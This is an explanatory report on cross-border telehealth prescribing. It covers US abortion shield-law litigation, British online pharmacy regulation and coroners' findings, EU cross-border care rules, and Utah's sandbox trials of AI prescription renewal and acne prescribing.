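Even if the missing patients had serious adverse events at ten times the known rate, about 53 of them would have had one, and the rate for the whole group would still be only 1.1%. The completion rate fell to 97.1% when the researchers counted as failures 25 patients whom the clinics had referred for in-person care and then lost track of.

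Patients may also misjudge or misstate how long they have been pregnant. The review *Medication abortion via digital health in the United States* describes 131 people who obtained pills remotely at 13 weeks or later, 43% of whom received additional care. Upadhyay and colleagues found no abortions that turned out to be beyond ten weeks, but they could not check the patients who were lost to follow-up.

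The study had no in-person group of its own. The British study *Effectiveness, safety and acceptability of no‐test medical abortion* (Aiken, Lohr and colleagues, 2021) compared 22,158 abortions that followed an in-person visit and a scan with 29,984 from the months after providers introduced telehealth and dropped the routine scan. Success and complication rates were similar.

There is less evidence about patients in states with bans, who may put off going to hospital because they fear the police. Louisiana has identified two women who needed emergency care in 2025 after taking pills from other states, which cost its Medicaid programme $92,000. These cases show that complications occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

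### How a shield law works

About half the states have shield laws for reproductive care, according to Network for Public Health Law's *Reproductive Health Care Shield Laws* (2025), although most do not extend to telehealth patients in states with bans. Their opponents have catalogued the usual provisions in the States of Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama's *Motion for Leave to File Bill of Complaint*. Suppose a woman in Texas contacts a doctor in a state that has all of them:

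1. The doctor prescribes the pills and a pharmacy mails them. The law allows this to happen almost anonymously, so Texas may struggle to find out who prescribed them.
2. Texas investigates. Officials in the doctor's state may not help, and the state's prescription database may not release its abortion data.
3. Texas sues the doctor in a Texas court and wins by default because she stays away. To collect the money, it has to register the judgment where she lives, and officials there refuse.
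4. Texas charges her with a crime and asks her governor to hand her over. The governor refuses.
5. Texas complains to the board that licensed her. The board may not discipline her for this care, and her insurer may not drop her.
6. The doctor sues the people who brought the case against her.

The provisions depend on one another, because a doctor who was safe from extradition could still lose her licence. That is how Washington State stopped the doctor who had prescribed Viagra to a Kansas teenager. The protection also ends at the state border, so a doctor takes a risk whenever she leaves the state.

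Medical boards generally hold that care takes place where the patient is. Shield laws instead protect care based on where the doctor is, which is closer to the European Union's approach to telehealth between its member states.

Some of these laws also bind private organisations that hold records. In 2023 Texas demanded information from Seattle Children's Hospital about gender-affirming care for Texans. The hospital cited a Washington law that forbids providers of electronic communication services from answering such requests. Texas withdrew the demand in 2024, and the hospital agreed not to do business in Texas. *New York Shield Law guidance explains protections and health-record rules* (2026) describes what New York requires of businesses before they release records covered by its law.

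### Two cases against one New York doctor

In December 2024 Texas sued Maggie Carpenter, a New York doctor, for prescribing abortion pills to a Texas patient. It accused her of breaking its abortion ban and practising medicine without a Texas licence. She did not respond, and on 13 February 2025 a Texas court ordered her to pay $100,000 and to stop prescribing the pills to Texans.

Texas then asked the clerk's office in Ulster County, where Carpenter lives, to register the judgment. The acting clerk, Taylor Bruck, refused twice, and Texas asked a New York court to compel him. In October 2025 the court sided with Bruck. It found that Carpenter's alleged conduct was exactly what the shield law was designed to protect, according to UCLA Law's *Shield Law Challenges* (2026).

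Texas relies on the Constitution's Full Faith and Credit Clause, which generally requires states to honour one another's court judgments. New York's best answer is an exception that the US Supreme Court described in 1892. A state need not enforce another state's "penal" judgment, meaning one that punishes a wrong against the public instead of compensating a victim. Even a civil judgment can be penal in this sense. The exception seems to fit Carpenter's case because Texas itself sought the $100,000 civil penalty. Texas can reply that the exception should not let a state ignore a judgment just because it dislikes the judgment's purpose.

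The New York court did not settle the constitutional question. Alicia Bannon of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, explained that Texas had raised the clause in its briefs but not in its petition, so the court ruled that the question was "not at issue". Texas has appealed.

A Louisiana grand jury indicted Carpenter in January 2025 in a case about a mother who allegedly obtained the pills and told her teenage daughter to take them. On the day the Texas court issued its judgment, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite Carpenter to Louisiana.

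Louisiana can probably charge a doctor who has never set foot there, under the reasoning that let California prosecute the Colorado psychiatrist Christian Hageseth, but it still has to get her into a courtroom. An earlier Supreme Court decision lets courts make a governor hand over a suspect, but The New York Sun's *Could Louisiana Go to Court To Force New York To Hand Over* points out that this case raises a new question. The Constitution's extradition clause covers people who flee from one state to another, and Carpenter was accused of prescribing from New York.

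If the allegation about the mother is true, it also shows a problem with remote prescribing that would exist even if every state allowed abortion. A doctor who never meets the patient cannot easily tell who will take the drug or whether she wants to.

### Lawsuits by private citizens

Texas's House Bill 7, in force since 4 December 2025, lets private citizens sue anyone who makes, distributes, mails or provides abortion pills to or from the state. The minimum penalty is $100,000, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Protecting Doctors from Texas's Bounty Hunter Law*. The Center represents the first doctor sued under the law, Remy Coeytaux of California.

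The plaintiff, a Texan named Rodriguez, was already suing Coeytaux in federal court over his former partner's abortion, and added the new claim in February 2026. His *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that another man paid Coeytaux $150 through Venmo and received the pills at his house in Galveston County. Rodriguez attached the Venmo receipt, so he did not need help from California officials to document the payment.

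Private suits might avoid the exception for penal judgments, because the money goes to a private plaintiff. But a fixed $100,000 award to someone who need not show any loss still looks like a punishment. A plaintiff who wins in federal court also has an advantage over Texas, because he can register the judgment with a federal court in the doctor's state without going through a county clerk.

A California law lets people sue over "abusive litigation" meant to punish care the state protects. Rodriguez is challenging that law too, and his case was still pending in March 2026. By then Louisiana had also indicted Coeytaux, and California's governor had refused to extradite him.

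### States against states

On 30 September 2026 Louisiana, Arkansas and Alabama asked the US Supreme Court to hear a suit against New York, Massachusetts and California. The court can hear disputes between states directly but rarely does. The plaintiff states argue that the court returned abortion policy to each state in 2022, and that shield laws let a few states make that policy for the others. They rely on the Full Faith and Credit Clause, the dormant commerce clause and the equal sovereignty of the states, and also call the shield laws a public nuisance.

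#WeCount, a project of the Society of Family Planning, estimates that about 1,000 abortions a month in Louisiana, 700 in Alabama and 300 in Arkansas use drugs from other states. That would be roughly 24,000 a year in three states with bans. KFF reports from the same project that clinicians provided about 55% of telehealth abortions in June 2025 under shield laws, to people in states that ban abortion or its provision by telemedicine.

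In their *Brief in Opposition* (2026), filed on 30 November, New York, Massachusetts and California reply that other courts can hear these claims. They also argue that their opponents wrongly challenge many separate provisions as if they were one, and have not shown that those provisions cause the harm. The last argument is somewhat persuasive, because ending the shield laws would not stop overseas suppliers.

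Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told the Associated Press that the case would be stronger if the three states had first asked the highest court of a shield-law state to make its officials cooperate.

Each side accuses the other, with some reason, of imposing its laws beyond its borders. Louisiana cannot effectively enforce a ban its legislature passed. But if Louisiana won, New York might have to use its own courts and police to punish care that New York's legislature chose to protect. Another state could also use New York's method against it by shielding people who send New Yorkers a treatment that New York bans.

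### The attempt to bring back the in-person rule

Restoring the federal rule would let states with bans avoid the problem of extradition, because certified prescribers everywhere would have to stop mailing mifepristone. Louisiana sued the FDA in October 2025, arguing that the agency had dropped the rule without good reason in 2023 and that mailing the drug violates the Comstock Act, an 1873 anti-obscenity law.

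| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | The FDA announces a new safety review |
| April 2026 | A federal court finds that Louisiana is likely to win, but pauses the case so that the FDA can finish its review |
| 1 May 2026 | A federal appeals court restores in-person dispensing nationwide, with immediate effect |
| 14 May 2026 | After a temporary pause, the US Supreme Court blocks that order while the case continues |
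| 9 September 2026 | The appeals court hears arguments, and its judges question whether Louisiana has the right to sue |

Louisiana says that mailed pills undermine its ban and have cost its Medicaid programme money. The FDA and the manufacturers reply that these harms are too remote from a rule about how to dispense a drug. If such harms were grounds to sue, a state could challenge any federal policy that sent someone to hospital, such as a higher speed limit. The manufacturers add that Louisiana's real complaint is about other states' shield laws.

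The FDA has defended itself in the lower courts, but when it announced its review, it cited a "lack of adequate consideration" behind its earlier decisions. The appeals court treated that statement as an admission when it restored the rule in May. Other courts disagree about the evidence. One in Washington upheld the 2023 changes, and one in Hawaii held that the agency had not properly explained the restrictions it kept.

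In early December 2026, patients can still receive mifepristone by mail. The FDA expects to finish its safety study by mid-December and report by March 2027, and will then decide whether to change the rules, according to ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026). The study searches reports of injuries and side effects from health networks and insurers, so it could find patients who never replied to their clinic. The Supreme Court's order keeps the current rules in place until the justices have considered the case again, whatever the appeals court decides.

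If the in-person dispensing requirement returned, it would also apply in states where abortion is legal. Some clinics would continue to provide abortions remotely using only misoprostol, the second of the two drugs. KFF puts the effectiveness of misoprostol alone at about 80% to 100%, compared with 92% to 99.7% for the two drugs together, and it can cause more pain and bleeding. Louisiana defends the requirement on safety grounds, but it could leave some patients with a less effective treatment.

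A state that bans certain advice from medical AI assistants may likewise be unable to enforce the ban if the maker's home state refuses to cooperate. An assistant that explains how to take mifepristone could expose its maker to a lawsuit in Texas, even if California law protects the same help. One state may also demand the maker's records of users' questions while another forbids the maker to release them.

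## Online pharmacies and cross-border care in Britain and the European Union

An American state usually applies its own rules to any doctor who treats its residents remotely. The European Union instead applies the rules of the doctor's country when a doctor in one member state remotely treats a patient in another. Britain, which has left the EU, has no general requirement for an in-person examination. It licenses online pharmacies and makes them responsible for the safety of what they supply, even when another company employs the prescriber.

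### Who regulates a British online pharmacy

According to the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), every pharmacy in Great Britain has to register with it, including those that post prescription drugs to patients who order on a website and fill in a questionnaire. The council inspects pharmacies and can act against the owner, the pharmacist in charge and the staff.

If a separate company in England provides the doctor, that company generally answers to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and care services. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have equivalent regulators. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approves drugs and pursues illegal sellers. Pharmacy Business reported that it removes hundreds of websites a year.

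A single purchase can therefore involve several regulators, and coroners have questioned whether their oversight has gaps. After Katie Corrigan died from codeine she had obtained from online pharmacies, a coroner called for the CQC to regulate online providers more widely, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Coroner’s report recommends tightening regulation around forms of codeine and morphine*.

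### What coroners found

A coroner must send a report to anyone they believe could prevent deaths similar to the one they investigated. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government warned repeatedly to better regulate supply of drugs online* counted 20 such reports about online drug supply between July 2013 and March 2023. Some concerned illegal substances or foreign sellers, but others involved registered pharmacies.

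Ania Sohail was a patient in a psychiatric unit when she died of an overdose in June 2021. The coroner's report, *Ania Sohail* (McKenna, 2023), records that she had bought a heart medicine seven times from four online pharmacies. On each questionnaire she denied having a mental disorder and refused to let the prescriber contact her GP (family doctor). Each pharmacy had its own checks against overprescribing, but none could see what the others had supplied. The prescribers would have decided differently if they had known.

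Duncan Rudkin, then the GPhC's chief executive, told the journal that each pharmacy might do a reasonable job while nobody saw the whole picture. He called this a problem "way beyond the remit of the GPhC".

Kim Robinson died in Suffolk in May 2024. Someone close to her controlled her access to her usual medicines, but she gave an online service false details and received a parcel addressed to her. The prescriber could not see her GP records and would not have prescribed if he had seen them, according to *Kim Robinson* (Parsley, 2025). The same coroner's court had warned the government about online prescriptions in 2019.

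Parsley's report is dated 31 January 2025, and the GPhC published stricter guidance in February, so the report is very unlikely to have prompted the guidance. In *Online pharmacies to strengthen safeguards to prevent unsafe supply of medicines*, the council attributed the change to its own inspections and investigations, which had found too many unsafe supplies, and did not cite any particular death.

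### Which drugs need more than a questionnaire

When a pharmacy supplies any drug after an online consultation, the patient and the prescriber must be able to ask each other questions. The GPhC's *Guidance for registered pharmacies providing pharmacy services at a distance* (2025) also gives a non-exhaustive list of drugs that a prescriber should not prescribe on the basis of a questionnaire alone.

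| Type of drug | What the prescriber or pharmacy must do |
|---|---|
| Antibiotics and other antimicrobials | Verify the patient's information and follow guidelines on responsible use |
| Drugs liable to misuse, such as opioids, sedatives and stimulants | Also confirm that the drug suits the patient, for example with the GP or from records |
| Drugs that are especially dangerous in overdose | The same |
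| Drugs for long-term conditions, such as diabetes and epilepsy | Verify the medical history with the GP, another provider or records, and make sure someone monitors the patient |
| Weight-loss drugs | Verify weight, height or body mass index (BMI) by video, in person, from records or with another provider |
| Drugs that require a physical examination, such as some cosmetic treatments | Verify the patient's information and arrange a suitable consultation |
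| Newer drugs under additional safety monitoring | Verify the patient's information |

For antibiotics, a conversation with the patient can count as verification, although a person who lied on the form can lie again. The check is stricter for long-term conditions, where the prescriber must confirm the patient's history through someone else or from records.

The guidance rules out checking a patient's weight by telephone before supplying weight-loss drugs, because the patient could repeat a false figure. A man who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 80 kilograms has a BMI of 26, usually too low for a drug such as Wegovy. If he enters 100 kilograms on the online form, his BMI comes out as 33, which would normally qualify. A video call or a recent entry in his GP's records would make the false figure much harder to pass off.

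The guidance would have made it harder for Ania Sohail to obtain her medicine, but not impossible. If a patient refuses to involve their GP, the prescriber may still prescribe, but must consider whether the patient could come to serious harm by also getting the drug elsewhere, and must record the reasons for the decision. Pharmacies should also use software to flag repeated orders to one address or from one payment card. But the guidance did not create a shared record of what different pharmacies supply, and the lack of one was the coroner's main concern.

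It also tells pharmacies not to reward prescribers for issuing prescriptions. The payments that the American company Done made for quick refills would probably conflict with that.

### Inspections and enforcement

Online pharmacies have done worse than others at inspection, though the gap has narrowed.

| Period | Online pharmacies that met all standards | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 71% | 85% of all pharmacies |
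| April 2024 to January 2025 | 90% of 230 | 95.5% of 2,002 high street pharmacies |
| One quarter, reported in February 2026 | 81% | Not given |

The figures in the first row come from a GPhC letter that Pharmacy Business reported, and those in the second come from The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Online pharmacies more than twice as likely to fail regulatory standards*. The GPhC called the 81% a "dramatic improvement", although the figure was higher a year earlier. The two sources may not be comparable because the journal counted published reports and the GPhC counted a single quarter's inspections. Inspectors had also begun to apply the stricter guidance.

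The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) aims to inspect each new online pharmacy within six months of registration, but it met this target for only 38 of the 68 that registered between January and July 2025. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost half of online pharmacies not inspected within six months of registration*, the GPhC said that many of the others had not yet started trading properly, so inspectors had little to examine.

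The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) has punished some pharmacies for the failures that the guidance addresses. Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacies penalised for selling weight loss drugs without patient verification* reported action against at least 12 pharmacies over weight-loss drugs and nine others for relying too heavily on questionnaires. In the year to April 2026, the GPhC made 1,973 inspections of all kinds of pharmacy, 35% more than the year before, and issued 32 enforcement notices, according to Pharmacy Magazine's *GPhC inspections up 85% over two years* (2026). Of these, 22 imposed conditions, such as a ban on dispensing certain drugs, and ten required improvements.

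Such conditions can stop a dangerous service without a trial. Cases against individual professionals take much longer, and those that reached the council's disciplinary committee took a median of almost three years to close.

### The effect on patients

Complaints about weight-loss drugs rose from 208 in 2024 to 1,099 in 2025, according to the GPhC's *Weight management medicines and services* (2026). About half of the complaints over the two years concerned online pharmacies. Demand was growing, a price rise in September 2025 caused many complaints, and the most common complaints overall were about deliveries and refunds, so the increase does not show that care became five times worse. The review also relied on what people first reported, not on the results of investigations.

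Inadequate BMI checks accounted for 11% of complaints. Some people said pharmacies accepted photographs that customers could easily alter. Others objected to the checks themselves. Pharmacies had asked customers for photographs in their underwear, and some pharmacies wrongly said that the GPhC required this. Wheelchair users had sent readings from a hoist scale, which weighs a person in a sling, but pharmacies had rejected the readings as insufficient. A check meant to replace an examination can exclude patients if the pharmacy accepts only one kind of proof.

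### When the prescriber or the seller is abroad

A British pharmacy may supply drugs on a foreign doctor's prescription if the law allows that doctor to prescribe online for people in the UK. Under the guidance, the pharmacy must manage the "significant extra risks" involved. The doctor must be registered in the country where they work and follow UK prescribing guidelines, and the service must have enough insurance. The website must name the doctor and the country of registration. Pharmacies must not work with providers that try to avoid UK regulation.

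The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) can restrict a pharmacy that fills prescriptions from a doctor in another country, although it cannot strike off the doctor. This power applies only if a British pharmacy is involved. A Kansas court in 1999 had no such power over a pharmacy in another state.

The MHRA and the police are responsible for dealing with foreign websites that post drugs directly to British customers. After a former paramedic, Jason Houghton, died in 2014, the Home Office said it had shut down the website that sold him drugs. But in March 2023 The Pharmaceutical Journal found the site, based in Pakistan, still selling diazepam and tramadol. Another coroner's report, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Susan Karakoc Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2024), describes a woman who made more than 100 purchases in little over a year from websites that bypassed the usual safety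 measures.

At a meeting in Parliament in June 2026, the GPhC asked internet companies to remove illegal pharmacy sites faster and payment providers to block the sites' transactions (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Social media companies must prioritise registered pharmacies to protect patients, says regulator*). The council has no power over search engines or banks, so these were only requests. It also began advertising on social media to teach people how to check its register (GPhC, *Council meeting*, 2026). In September it published a report calling fake online pharmacies a "growing and significant threat to patient safety" (summarised in Bone, *Search engines could prioritise GB-registered pharmacies to tackle online fakes*, 2026).

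### DocMorris and the EU logo

In 2000 DocMorris, a pharmacy in the Netherlands, began selling medicines online to customers in Germany, where mail-order sales were illegal. German pharmacists sued. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, decided the case in December 2003 and treated it as a question about trade in goods. The ban hurt foreign pharmacies more than German ones, which could still sell medicines in their shops. Germany therefore had to justify the ban on health grounds.

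The court held that Germany could not ban mail-order sales of non-prescription medicines approved there, since an online pharmacy could also give advice. Germany could ban mail-order sales of prescription medicines, because these carried greater risks and a country might reasonably want a pharmacist to check the prescription and hand over the medicine in person. Germany chose to allow both from 2004, but other member states may still forbid mail-order sales of prescription medicines.

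The EU later gave buyers a way to recognise legal sellers. Since 2015, websites that sell medicines to the public in the EU have had to display a common logo with a white cross and the flag of the country where the seller is based. Anyone can copy the logo, so buyers need to click on it to check that it leads to that country's official list of sellers and that the website is listed there.

It is uncertain how many buyers do this. Even a well-known logo would be little help to people who want a drug that no doctor would prescribe, since they have a reason to avoid legal pharmacies. Sellers in Great Britain lost the right to display the EU logo in January 2021. There was still no official replacement in February 2025, although the General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC) runs its own voluntary scheme.

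### Whose law governs a remote consultation

DocMorris concerned the sale of drugs, but in September 2025 the court ruled on remote care itself, in case C-115/24. A dentist in Austria worked with a German company that straightened teeth with clear plastic splints. She examined patients in her practice, and the company managed the treatment from Germany. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the Austrian dental association argued that dentists in Austria could not cooperate with foreign companies in this way.

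The court divided the treatment into two parts. The German company's remote services had to comply only with German law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and Austria's professional qualification rules would apply only if the company moved to Austria to provide care. The dentist's work was ordinary in-person care, which falls under the law of the country where it takes place, as ZWP online's *Telemedicine without borders* explains. Adding a video call to an in-person treatment therefore does not bring the whole treatment under the law of the remote provider's country.

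Suppose a woman in Vienna consults a doctor in Munich by video about high blood pressure. The table compares her position with that of a patient in Kentucky who consults a doctor in Ohio.

| | Vienna and Munich | Kentucky and Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Licence the doctor needs | German | Kentucky, unless an exception applies |
| Rules for the video consultation | German | Kentucky's |
| Authority that can discipline the doctor for it | German | Kentucky's board, and possibly Ohio's |
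| Rules for a blood test at a local clinic | Austrian | Kentucky's |

If the Munich doctor prescribes a tablet, an Austrian pharmacy can generally accept the prescription under EU law. But under the DocMorris judgment, Austria can forbid a German pharmacy from posting the tablet to the patient. The patient's country therefore keeps some control over how she gets the drug, even though the doctor's country controls the consultation.

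This arrangement makes it easier for patients to find a doctor abroad, especially in a small country with few specialists, and spares the doctor from learning 27 sets of professional rules. It also gives the main responsibility to the authority that can take away the doctor's licence. But a patient may have to complain to a foreign authority in another language, and companies have a reason to settle where the rules are weakest. National limits remain, and Taylor Wessing describes Germany's as narrow.

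A medical AI assistant could check what a person types against their health records, which may reveal an earlier overdose or a drug from another prescriber that a physical examination would miss. The assistant would need access to complete records, and a patient could avoid the check by withholding consent unless the assistant then refused to prescribe. If the EU's rule for telehealth applied to assistants, the protection of users everywhere would depend on how strict the regulator in the maker's country was.

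## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In the cases so far, a person signed each prescription, though some signed without reading it. In January 2026 Utah began a trial intended to let software renew prescriptions without a doctor checking each one first. In October it added a trial in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the first trial, and it is unclear whether federal law allows either trial.

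### The laws Utah set aside

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a state waives certain laws for a company for a limited time, under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run one. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot waive a rule alone. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign, which for medicine is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks for up to 12 months. The state can extend it, or end it at any time for any reason.

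Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39, signed an agreement in October 2025. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promises not to enforce three sets of rules as long as the company follows the agreed procedure:

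- the law against practising without a licence
- parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients
- the rules on unprofessional conduct, for doctors whose names appear on renewals but who have no contact with the patient

The last waiver weakens the state's assurance that a practitioner is accountable for each order. The office bases this assurance on the licensed doctor's name on every renewal, but under the agreement, the division will not discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the software.

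A patient who is harmed can still sue. The company must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI system, or insure itself, and its terms of use may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Federal law and privacy law continue to apply.

### How a renewal works

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of amlodipine, a blood pressure drug. Under the agreement, a renewal goes as follows:

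1. The website tells her that she is dealing with an AI system, how the company will use her data, and how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this before continuing.
2. She creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification service.
3. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name matches hers.
4. The software searches Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers her to a doctor.
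5. The chatbot asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
6. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software sends one for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. Otherwise it refers her to a doctor who works with Doctronic.

During the first stage of the trial, a doctor must approve each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Patients and their pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, patients have to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. *The Chatbot Will See You Now* (Zinsmaster, 2026) reports that the fee was $4 in February.

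The identity and database checks fix some weaknesses of questionnaire prescribing. A patient cannot easily invent a prescription or open several accounts, and the database may show a prescription she did not mention. But the software still relies on what she says about how she is doing, and nobody measures her blood pressure.

The trial began with 192 drugs, including contraceptives, blood thinners and treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper. The software cannot renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. Fortune (2026) reported that the trial also excluded injections, ADHD drugs and drugs for pain management, although the original list contained ibuprofen and celecoxib, two common painkillers. The list also contained cough medicines,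 even though the state described the programme as being for chronic conditions. The state later removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets.

### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes a higher figure from the state's report, 97%, which counts cases where at least one of two doctors agreed. The software referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

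For every 1,000 requests, the software would therefore recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would agree with. It would refer 280 patients to a doctor, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

Both doctors objected to the same renewal in 22 cases, or 3%. If each had objected at random to 9% of renewals, both would have objected to the same one less than 1% of the time. The larger overlap suggests that some of the objections reflected real problems, not just differences of opinion. The state analyzed the disagreements and rated the risks as generally mild.

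The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged the software's conversations with patients, so they could not notice a side effect that a patient never mentioned. The state has started an independent review.

An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly the first three months, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Some patients may have avoided running out of medicine, but the state had put off measuring this until later stages.

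Doctronic has said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from its own scientists' study of 500 urgent-care consultations, and refers to treatment plans, not prescription renewals. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the same consultations.

### Legion, Nolla and other trials

In April 2026, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reported Utah's agreement with Legion Health. Legion's software can renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, mainly for depression and anxiety, but not for antipsychotics or sedatives such as Xanax. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

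The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion's software to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short of this standard if the state measured agreement in the same way.

Utah announced three more trials in October, all of which could eventually run without human review of each case (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In two of the trials, August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither of these had begun by 8 October.

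The third trial, from Nolla Health, goes further because its software issues first prescriptions. An adult with acne uploads photographs of their face and answers set questions, and the software chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, but no tablets. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that prices start at $4.99 a month. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases.

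All three companies start under close supervision, which loosens in stages. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes Nolla's stages.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve before issue | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | A second stage covering 500 patients |
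| Doctors review a sample | 5% to 10% each month | Monthly | Weekly |

The state's own description of trials like Nolla's is stricter in places. It requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement and no case in which the software failed to stop when it should have. A severe adverse event returns the service to full review by doctors.

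### What 100 cases without an error can show

If Nolla's software made a serious error with 3% of patients, it would have a 97% chance of handling any one patient safely and just under a 5% chance (0.97^100) of handling 100 in a row safely. A perfect first stage would therefore be unlikely at that error rate, but possible.

Statisticians usually rule out an error rate only if it would produce an error-free record less than 5% of the time. After *n* cases without an error, the highest rate they can't rule out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*.

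| Cases without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible | Errors per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | About 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But they depend on reviewers catching every serious error, later patients resembling the early ones, and the company not changing the software.

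Whether 100 cases are enough depends on how much harm an error can do. The wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation, and the patient can stop using it. But renewing a blood thinner for someone with internal bleeding could be fatal, and 120 such errors per 10,000 patients would be unacceptable.

The mix of drugs matters too. Doctronic's original agreement allowed the software to move to the second stage after 250 patients in total. If 2% of them had taken blood thinners, doctors would have checked only five such renewals, and finding no errors in five renewals is compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each drug group before that group moves to the second stage. The original drug list has at least nine groups, so doctors may have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the software can renew every drug without prior approval.

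The final stage is the weakest at finding rare errors. If the software issues 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error, doctors who check a random 10% will see such an error about once every ten months. Patients and pharmacists would have to report the rest.

### The medical board's letter

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, that the state suspend Doctronic's trial immediately. The signatories said the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was running. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also accused the state of letting financial motives override patient safety.

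The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

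The board's chair, Alan Smith, was blunter. Speaking only for himself, he told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that the state's message to the board was essentially "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it." He was particularly worried about the blood thinners, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor*.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians have also warned against AI prescribing, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen supported the board's request. Outside security researchers had got Doctronic's public chatbot to give dangerous advice, though the trial has some separate safeguards.

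Doctronic justifies its chatbot partly by the need for better access to care. According to its proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. The company also points out that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Compared with that practice, the chatbot's questions may be more thorough than ordinary care. But a patient's regular doctor can usually consult a medical record, and the AMA objects that the software lacks this context.

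The state had a good reason not to suspend the trial in April, because doctors were still checking every renewal. That reason does not address the board's objection to the later stages, when doctors will no longer check every renewal. The board cited no evidence that the trial had harmed anyone. The Texas board had also struggled to support its case against Teladoc with data, but it could make rules, while Utah's board could only advise.

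The letter may still have had some effect. The board has since set up a working group that discusses proposed trials with the state, and outside evaluators will also vet new proposals. According to Nolla, the company worked with the board before launching. In July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Its first term ran until October 2026, and it needed a new decision from the state to continue past that date.

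### Whether the software is a medical device

A state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, so Doctronic's agreement makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. When reporters asked whether Doctronic had sought permission from the FDA, its executives would not say.

Utah and Doctronic argue that renewing a prescription is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, disagrees. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), he writes that AI used this way meets the definition of a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. Some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt, but the exemption is harder to claim once no clinician makes the decision.

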